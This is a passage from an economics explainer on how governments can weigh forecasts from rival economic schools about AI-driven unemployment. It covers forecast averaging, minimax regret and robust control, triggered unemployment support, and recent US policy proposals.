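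Stacking works in much the same way. Yuling Yao and colleagues recommended it in 2018 for combining probability forecasts. They score each model on every observation after fitting it to the other observations, which stops a complicated model from gaining weight by memorising the data.

If one of the listed models is true, an optimal pool also ends up giving it all the weight, so assuming that none is true does little harm when data are plentiful. With less data, the weights are unreliable. In the example, a different run of 100 quarters from the same economy could easily contain 16 or 24 jumps instead of 20, and the best weight for the full-employment model would then be 80% or 53%, respectively.

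Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true. Nobody believes that any school's model of AI is true in every detail, so an optimal pool is a better way to combine their forecasts. But a school's core assumption can be true even if every model that contains it is false. An economist can sensibly be 80% sure that spending limits output in the long run without giving a particular Post Keynesian model 80% of the weight in a forecast, because that model also contains guesses about prices, investment and the speed of adoption.

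### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging helps because forecasters' mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that they share do not. If each of *n* forecasts is typically wrong by σ, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average is typically wrong by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If forecasts are each typically wrong by 2 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, an average of four is typically wrong by 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, an average of four is typically wrong by 1.6 points, and even an average of 100 is typically wrong by 1.4.

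The economists in the survey shared several influences. The forms showed them charts of each variable's history, and Karger and colleagues think this may have drawn their forecasts too close to past values. The question about AI progress also included what members of an earlier panel had expected other experts to choose: 30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. The economists then gave moderate progress a 47% probability, though they put more on slow and less on rapid than those figures. Models can also share an error, as the European Commission's two models would if the automation scenarios they both use were wrong.

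An equal-weighted average can also count similar models several times. In the invented economy, the neoclassical run ends with 100 people in work, the Post Keynesian run with 68 and the Marxian run (with the AI system in place) with 80, so the average is 83. If two more neoclassical models also forecast 100, the average rises to 90 with no new evidence about the economy. Acemoglu's model, Korinek and Suh's model and GATE are real examples of similar models, since all three divide production into tasks and assume that people buy whatever the economy makes.

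A modeller can fix this by giving each school a third of the weight and dividing it among that school's models. But the modeller then has to decide what counts as a school. If New Keynesians count separately from neoclassical economists and also forecast full employment in the long run, the average rises from 83 to 87.

An optimal pool deals with exact copies better, because adding a copy can't improve the combined score. But Geweke and Amisano found that a model's positive weight can drop to zero when another model is removed from the pool. The weight therefore measures how much a model adds to the others, not the probability that its school is right.

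### No past data on advanced AI

All these methods learn their weights from past forecasts, but no economy has yet had AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The weights will help only if the models that forecast well before such AI also forecast well once it exists. Those models may not if, as Korinek and Suh suggest, wages held up in the past because machines could do only some tasks.

Long forecasts make the shortage worse. With a lead of 0.05 per observation, a model needs 92 observations to reach 99% of the weight. If each observation comes from a separate 25-year forecast, that takes 2,300 years. US quarterly output figures start in 1947, which is enough for three such forecasts that don't overlap.

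Researchers can already start to score the survey's shorter-term forecasts, which cover unemployment and inflation for March 2026 and growth over the year to the end of 2026. Karger and colleagues hope to learn over time whose predictions about AI are most accurate. But the schools mostly agree about the next few quarters, when investment in AI keeps spending high, and someone who forecasts unemployment well for the next six months may have no special insight into 2050. A new survey would also be useful because AI has advanced a good deal since this one closed.

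Without relevant data, forecasters usually weight models equally. Equal weights often do about as well as estimated weights, because a poor estimate of the best weights can produce worse forecasts than equal weights would. Weighting the four schools equally would still be a judgement, since the weight each school gets depends on which models are included.

### The case for averaging

A simple average has a mathematical guarantee:

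squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

The last term can't be negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual forecasts, and averaging helps more when they disagree more. The three forecasts of 100, 68 and 80 jobs average 83. If 85 people turn out to have work, the average is closer than any of the three. If 100 do, the neoclassical forecast is right and the average misses by 17, but picking a school at random would give a root-mean-square error of 22. Likewise, pooled probabilities never have a worse log score than the individual forecasts' average log score.

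This matters to a government because it doesn't know in advance which school will forecast best. Following one school alone amounts to giving the others zero weight, which is a far stronger claim than weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

The average forecast of 2% can be useful even though neither model predicts it. Suppose a finance ministry must plan for one figure, given a 70% chance of 5% growth and a 30% chance of a 5% contraction. If the loss rises with the square of the error, planning for 5% gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 10² = 30. Planning for 2% gives 0.7 × 3² + 0.3 × 7² = 21, the lowest possible. But if the loss is proportional to the error, the ministry should plan for 5%, which gives an expected loss of 3, compared with 4.2 for 2%.

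Pooling forecasts also keeps the unpopular one visible. The ministry can see that it has put a 30% chance on a slump and ask whether the country's unemployment insurance would withstand one.

### The case against

An average doesn't show why the models differ, and the reason often matters more than the size of the gap. Suppose the government in the invented economy considers a deficit of 21. In the Post Keynesian run, this raises output from 85 to 125. In the neoclassical run, it doesn't raise output because everybody already has a job. With equal weights, the average effect is a gain of 20, which would be wrong whichever school was right. The government would do better to check vacancies and idle machines when it has to decide, and use the figure from the model that fits.

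Averaging probabilities also requires taking a side in the dispute about uncertainty. Post Keynesians who follow Keynes deny that anyone can list all the possible outcomes in the distant future, let alone their probabilities, so asking them for a probability to combine with a neoclassical economist's means rejecting part of their theory.

This objection is weaker for quantities whose possible values can be listed. The share of adults with jobs in 2050, for example, must be between 0% and 100%, and an economist who refuses to give odds still has to act as if some values were more likely than others. The objection is stronger against assigning probabilities to the models themselves, because nobody can list all the theories that economists might hold in 2050.

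The most serious problem is choosing the weights. When models disagree about a number, such as how many of their tasks firms will automate, their forecasts usually fall along one range, and a moderate change in the weights moves the average a little, but when they disagree about closure, their forecasts can have opposite signs. In the boom and slump example, the average is 2% with a weight of 0.7 on the boom model, zero with 0.5 and −1% with 0.4. There are no data on advanced AI that could show which weight is right, so whoever sets the weights also decides whether the official forecast is growth or decline.

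Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing each model's forecast, the weights and the full pooled distribution, so that readers can see the two peaks and apply their own weights. A government can also compare how its policies would perform under each model, without averaging the forecasts.

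## Choosing policy without agreeing on a model

A government has to prepare for job losses from AI before anyone knows which school is right. Economists call doubt about which model is right "model uncertainty", to distinguish it from doubt about the numbers inside one model. The government can work out how well each policy would do under each model and look for one that does tolerably well under all of them, instead of averaging the models' forecasts.

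Suppose a country's economists think that as AI spreads, either displaced workers will find new jobs, as in the neoclassical run of the invented economy, or spending will fall short, as in the Post Keynesian run. The government can do nothing, pass a law now that automatically starts support for the unemployed once unemployment reaches a set level, or set up a large permanent programme, such as a public job for anyone who wants one. The table gives invented losses in percent of GDP, including the cost of the policy.

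| Policy | Jobs return | Demand falls short |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 |
| Triggered support | 0.5 | 3 |
| Large permanent programme | 4 | 1 |

If jobs return, triggered support still costs a little, because the government has to keep the system ready and may pay out after a false alarm. The large programme costs more because it employs people whom firms would have hired.

An economist would first drop any policy that does worse than another under every model. Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné (2009), in *Economic Policy when Models Disagree*, object that this can leave many policies, including some that do very badly under one model. Here it leaves all three policies.

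### Three rules for one table

A government that is willing to assign probabilities to the rival models can choose the policy with the lowest expected loss across them. Brock, Durlauf and West (2004) argue in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation* that economists should include uncertainty about the model in this calculation like any other uncertainty, instead of picking one model first.

| Chance that demand falls short | No action | Triggered support | Large programme |
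|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Triggered support has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a shortfall is between about 7% and 64%. A neoclassical economist who puts the chance at 10% and a Post Keynesian who puts it at 60% would therefore choose the same policy. A pooled forecast changes whenever the weights do, but this choice stays the same over a wide range of weights. The two economists would choose different policies if the neoclassical economist were 97% sure that jobs return or the Post Keynesian were 80% sure that they don't.

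A government that can't assign probabilities can instead compare each policy's worst loss. These are 10, 3 and 4, so triggered support, with a worst loss of 3, is again the best choice. Macroeconomists call this approach robust control. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who did the most to develop it, describe it in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* as a tool for decision makers who distrust their own model. Barlevy (2010) explains in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* that the planner starts from one model, considers all the models within a certain distance of it, and chooses the policy with the smallest worst loss.

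A planner who starts from a model in which everybody finds work, and looks only at similar models, may never consider a lasting slump. Brock and colleagues therefore include very different models from the beginning, and a government would have to do the same for AI.

Preparing for the worst can mean doing less. Suppose output is 10 too low, and each unit of public spending raises it by between 0.5 and 2. Spending 8 minimizes the largest possible miss, leaving output at most 6 too low or 6 too high. But if each unit might also lower output by 0.2, because it drives out private investment, minimizing the largest possible miss means spending nothing. Barlevy derives both results for a simple model. The schools disagree about whether spending can lower output, so under this approach a small chance of harm could block spending even if it would probably do a lot of good.

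The statistician Leonard Savage thought the worst-case rule too pessimistic and proposed comparing policies by regret. A policy's regret under a model is how much more it loses than the best available policy would lose under that model. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret across all models is smallest.

| Policy | Regret if jobs return | Regret if demand falls short | Largest regret |
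|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Triggered support | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Large permanent programme | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Triggered support is never the best policy in hindsight, but it is never more than 2 points worse than the best. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, prefers minimax regret because a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whichever model is right.

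Brock and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the planner gives some weight to the expected loss and the rest to the worst loss. An economist who puts the chance of a shortfall at 5% would narrowly prefer no action based on expected loss alone. If the same economist gave the worst loss a weight of 2%, they would choose triggered support, which has a weighted loss of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for no action.

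### Reporting the results model by model

Analysts can also give the government the whole table and let it choose the rule. Brock and colleagues suggest two summary measures. Outcome dispersion is how much the loss from one policy varies between models. In the example it is 10 points for no action, 3 for the large programme and 2.5 for triggered support. Action dispersion is how much the best policy varies between models, and here the best policy ranges from no action to the large programme. With this much variation, it would be risky for the government to pick one model and follow it.

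Their own test used two groups of 64 models. In each group, they compared a standard formula for setting interest rates with one tuned to the group's most probable model. In one group, the tuned formula did better under nearly all the models but made the economy unstable under a few. Those few had little weight in the average, so a central bank that looked only at the average might not have noticed the danger.

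Central banks have started to publish rival results side by side. In *Two Lenses on Climate Risk*, Baccianti, Champey and colleagues (2026) ran the same climate scenarios through the neoclassical GEM-E3 linked to a Post Keynesian model, and separately through a New Keynesian model. In the linked models, climate policy had stronger and faster effects when it took businesses by surprise. In the New Keynesian model, it had stronger and faster effects when businesses saw it coming, because they adjusted in advance. The researchers trace much of the gap to assumptions about expectations. Knowing this is more useful to a bank supervisor than the average of the two results.

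### Plans that change when indicators do

Triggered support does well because the government can wait for evidence before spending much. Economists call such a plan adaptive. The analyst decides in advance which figures to watch, what level should trigger action, and what the action will be.

Anthropic (2026) published a plan of this kind for the United States. It uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger, but advises governments to watch labour force participation, wages and the labour share as well. At unemployment of around 5%, the plan recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for every American. At around 10%, it would lengthen unemployment benefits and pay people who have used theirs up. It would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, if they bind every firm, since a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. A further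 tier covers a lasting break between work and income. Anthropic sells AI, and its plan leaves the rules on replacing workers until unemployment is more than double today's 4%.

According to the plan, support designed for a temporary shock can do harm if the shock is permanent, because it ties income more closely to jobs. An adaptive plan therefore needs conditions for ending each measure as well as for starting it.

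### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress have introduced a series of bills about AI and jobs, many of which would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers that the companies benefiting most from AI would pay for.

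Senator Ron Wyden's bill comes closest to the triggered support in the example. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, up from a maximum of 26 weeks now. A bill from Representative Greg Casar would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text their models process. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the money would pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. *Solidarity Insurance*, from the Political Economy Research Institute (PERI) in Massachusetts, goes further. It would let worker organisations run unemployment insurance and add a benefit for people displaced by AI, funded by taxes on AI platforms.

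None of these bills would shorten the working week, but Spencer argues for doing so in work on the economics of AI. On ownership, Anthropic's investment accounts could hold shares in AI companies, and Imas has suggested a state fund that pays dividends to everyone.

The table lists the school whose reasoning supports each idea most strongly. Individual economists may disagree with their school.

| Proposal | Strongest support | Why | Main objection |
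|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Neoclassical | People reach the new jobs sooner | Post Keynesian: it changes who gets a job, not how many jobs there are |
| Wage insurance | Neoclassical | A lower-paid job becomes worth taking | Marxian: it subsidises employers who pay little |
| Triggered benefits | Post Keynesian | Spending rises when it is too low | Neoclassical: people may look for work less |
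| Public jobs | Post Keynesian | The state hires when firms won't | Neoclassical: firms lose workers they need |
| Shorter hours, insurance run by workers | Institutionalist | New rules strengthen workers' bargaining power | Neoclassical: owners invest less |
| Public ownership of AI | Marxian | Profits go to the public instead of private owners | Institutionalist: ownership changes little if managers still decide |

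Evidence can weaken some of these objections. Anthropic cites studies showing that longer unemployment benefits in the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. If the same is true when AI causes the job losses, neoclassical economists have less reason to oppose triggered benefits.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% of economists supported retraining, but its record is mixed. Tawil cites research on a large US programme whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught went out of date. Courses in technical subjects have worked better than those in sales or services, but AI threatens technical jobs most. Anthropic points to better results from short programmes that train people for particular employers.

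Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job with lower pay. If someone who earned 60,000 finds work at 40,000, the government might pay 10,000 a year for two years. In a US study that Karger and colleagues summarise, wage insurance got people back to work almost four months sooner, raised their total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany found less encouraging results. The American workers had lost their jobs to foreign trade while other jobs were available. If jobs were scarce across the economy, one person's quicker return to work might only leave someone else unemployed.

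A government that can't tell whether retraining or wage insurance works better could use both. Suppose insurance might leave a displaced worker up to 3,000 a year better off than retraining would, or up to 1,000 worse off. Insuring everyone risks an average regret of 1,000, and retraining everyone risks 3,000. If the government randomly insures three-quarters of the workers and retrains the rest, the largest average regret falls to 750. Manski proves that minimax regret leads to such a split whenever either of two treatments might be better. The government could also compare the two groups later and move people to whichever programme worked better.

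Some proposals would not tie support for workers to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends helping people who lose a job for any reason, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* rejects special aid for coders. This approach suits a government weighing forecasts from several schools, because officials don't need to prove that AI caused a particular layoff.

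Others argue that policymakers needn't wait until they know the scale or pace of displacement. Evermore's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) both take this position. The argument is strong for cheap measures, such as repairing the benefit system, but weaker for a programme that would cost 4% of GDP if jobs returned.

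### Who decides which models count

The best policy depends on which columns someone chooses to include in the table. Doing nothing is best if the table omits the shortfall, and the large programme is best if it omits the return of jobs.

Barlevy contrasts this with a puzzle about a hiker lost in a forest, who is one mile from a straight road but doesn't know its direction. The hiker can follow a path that is sure to reach the road within about 6.4 miles, because the road must touch the circle with a one-mile radius around the starting point. Economists don't have such a clearly defined set of possibilities. In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, Onatski and Stock (2000) found that the policy with the best worst-case outcome depends strongly on how the analyst describes the uncertainty.

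A very unlikely model can determine which policy is chosen, and the economist Lars Svensson criticised robust control for this reason. Suppose we add a model in which AI replaces nearly all work, and the losses are 40 with no action, 30 with triggered support and 15 with the large programme. The large programme now has the smallest worst-case loss. It also has the smallest maximum regret, at 4, compared with 15 for triggered support and 25 for no action.

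Barlevy replies that nobody can call a model unlikely after admitting that they can't assign probabilities, and that a policy built for the worst case often does well in similar cases too. The first reply goes too far, because economists who can't give an exact probability can often give an upper limit, and that may be enough. If the other two worlds split the remaining probability 80 to 20 in favour of jobs returning, the large programme has the lowest expected loss only when the extreme world's probability is above about 14%. An economist who is sure that probability is below 5% can keep triggered support.

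Hansen and Sargent limit their list to models that are hard to distinguish from the starting one using past data. This test is less helpful for advanced AI, for which no such data exist. An analyst could instead include only models published in full, with a mechanism and at least one prediction for a specific date.

The choice under minimax regret can also depend on which policies are on the list. Suppose an official adds a still larger programme that costs 12 if jobs return but leaves the country 3 better off in a shortfall. Minimax regret would not select this programme, but adding it raises the regret of triggered support in a shortfall from 2 to 6 and that of the original large programme from 0 to 4, so the government would switch to the original large programme. Expected value does not have this flaw. An analyst who uses minimax regret should therefore check whether removing any other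 policy from the list changes the choice.

### When the trigger comes too late

Triggered support loses its advantage if it starts late. If the delay raised its loss in a shortfall from 3 to 4.5, a government following the worst-case rule would switch to the large programme, whose worst loss is 4. A government using minimax regret would keep triggered support until its loss in a shortfall passed 5.

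Extended unemployment benefits are often delayed. Anthropic notes that the US programme for them, created in 1970, can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, many states took months to pay these extensions because their computer systems were old.

The unemployment rate can also miss people who need help. About 6.8 million Americans are unemployed now. If everyone who lost a job kept looking, about 7.7 million more people would have to lose their jobs before unemployment reached the 8.5% in Wyden's bill. If half of them stopped looking, about 14 million would have to lose their jobs. Counting benefit claims may be no better, since Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment. Benefits based on past wages also miss young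 people who were never hired.

A government can reduce these problems by using several triggers, any one of which is enough to start support. One could be the share of adults aged 25 to 54 with a job, which falls when people lose work, whether or not they keep looking. More sensitive triggers cause more false alarms, but in the example, even if false alarms raised the cost of triggered support from 0.5 to 2 when jobs return, its largest regret would still be 2.

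### When the schools want different things

The table so far includes only lost GDP, but the schools also disagree about what counts as a loss. If an economist thinks unemployment itself does as much harm as the lost output, the losses in a shortfall double to 20, 6 and 2. Triggered support and the large programme then tie, each with a largest regret of 4, and anyone who gave unemployment more weight would choose the large programme.

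In *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, Manski treats some disagreements about values, such as the choice of discount rate, in the same way as disagreements about facts. The discount rate determines how much a planner cares about the future, so it matters for Anthropic's investment accounts, which take decades to grow. A payout of 100 in 30 years is worth 74 today at a rate of 1%, but 23 at 5%. An analyst can add a column for each rate and look for a policy that does well in all of them.

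This works only if the goals can be measured in the same unit. A Marxian who wants workers to own the machines would not see triggered benefits as 2 points short of the best policy, because the benefits leave ownership unchanged, and a table in percent of GDP can't resolve that disagreement.

People with different goals can still agree on limits. *Robust Policy Strategies* (2021) contrasts worst-case planning with robust satisficing, in which a government decides what result it would accept and looks for the policy that achieves it under the widest range of conditions. If no member of a committee will accept a loss above 3.5% of GDP, only triggered support meets that limit. Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné assume that committees work similarly, rejecting any policy that does very badly in one member's model. A Marxian on the committee could vote for triggered benefits as a minimum and keep campaigning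 for public ownership.

### Steps for an analyst

1. Separate the decisions that the government has to make now from those that can wait.
2. Publish a rule for admitting models, and include at least one model from each school that meets it.
3. Ask supporters of each model to calculate what every policy would do under it, with results for jobs and wages as well as GDP.
4. Show the government this table before averaging anything.
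5. Find the largest regret of each policy, and the range of probabilities over which each has the lowest expected loss.
6. Remove each model and each policy in turn to see whether the choice changes.
7. For any policy with a trigger, fix the indicators, the levels and the conditions for ending it in law, and calculate how late it could start before another policy would be better.
8. Set a date for repeating the exercise with new data.
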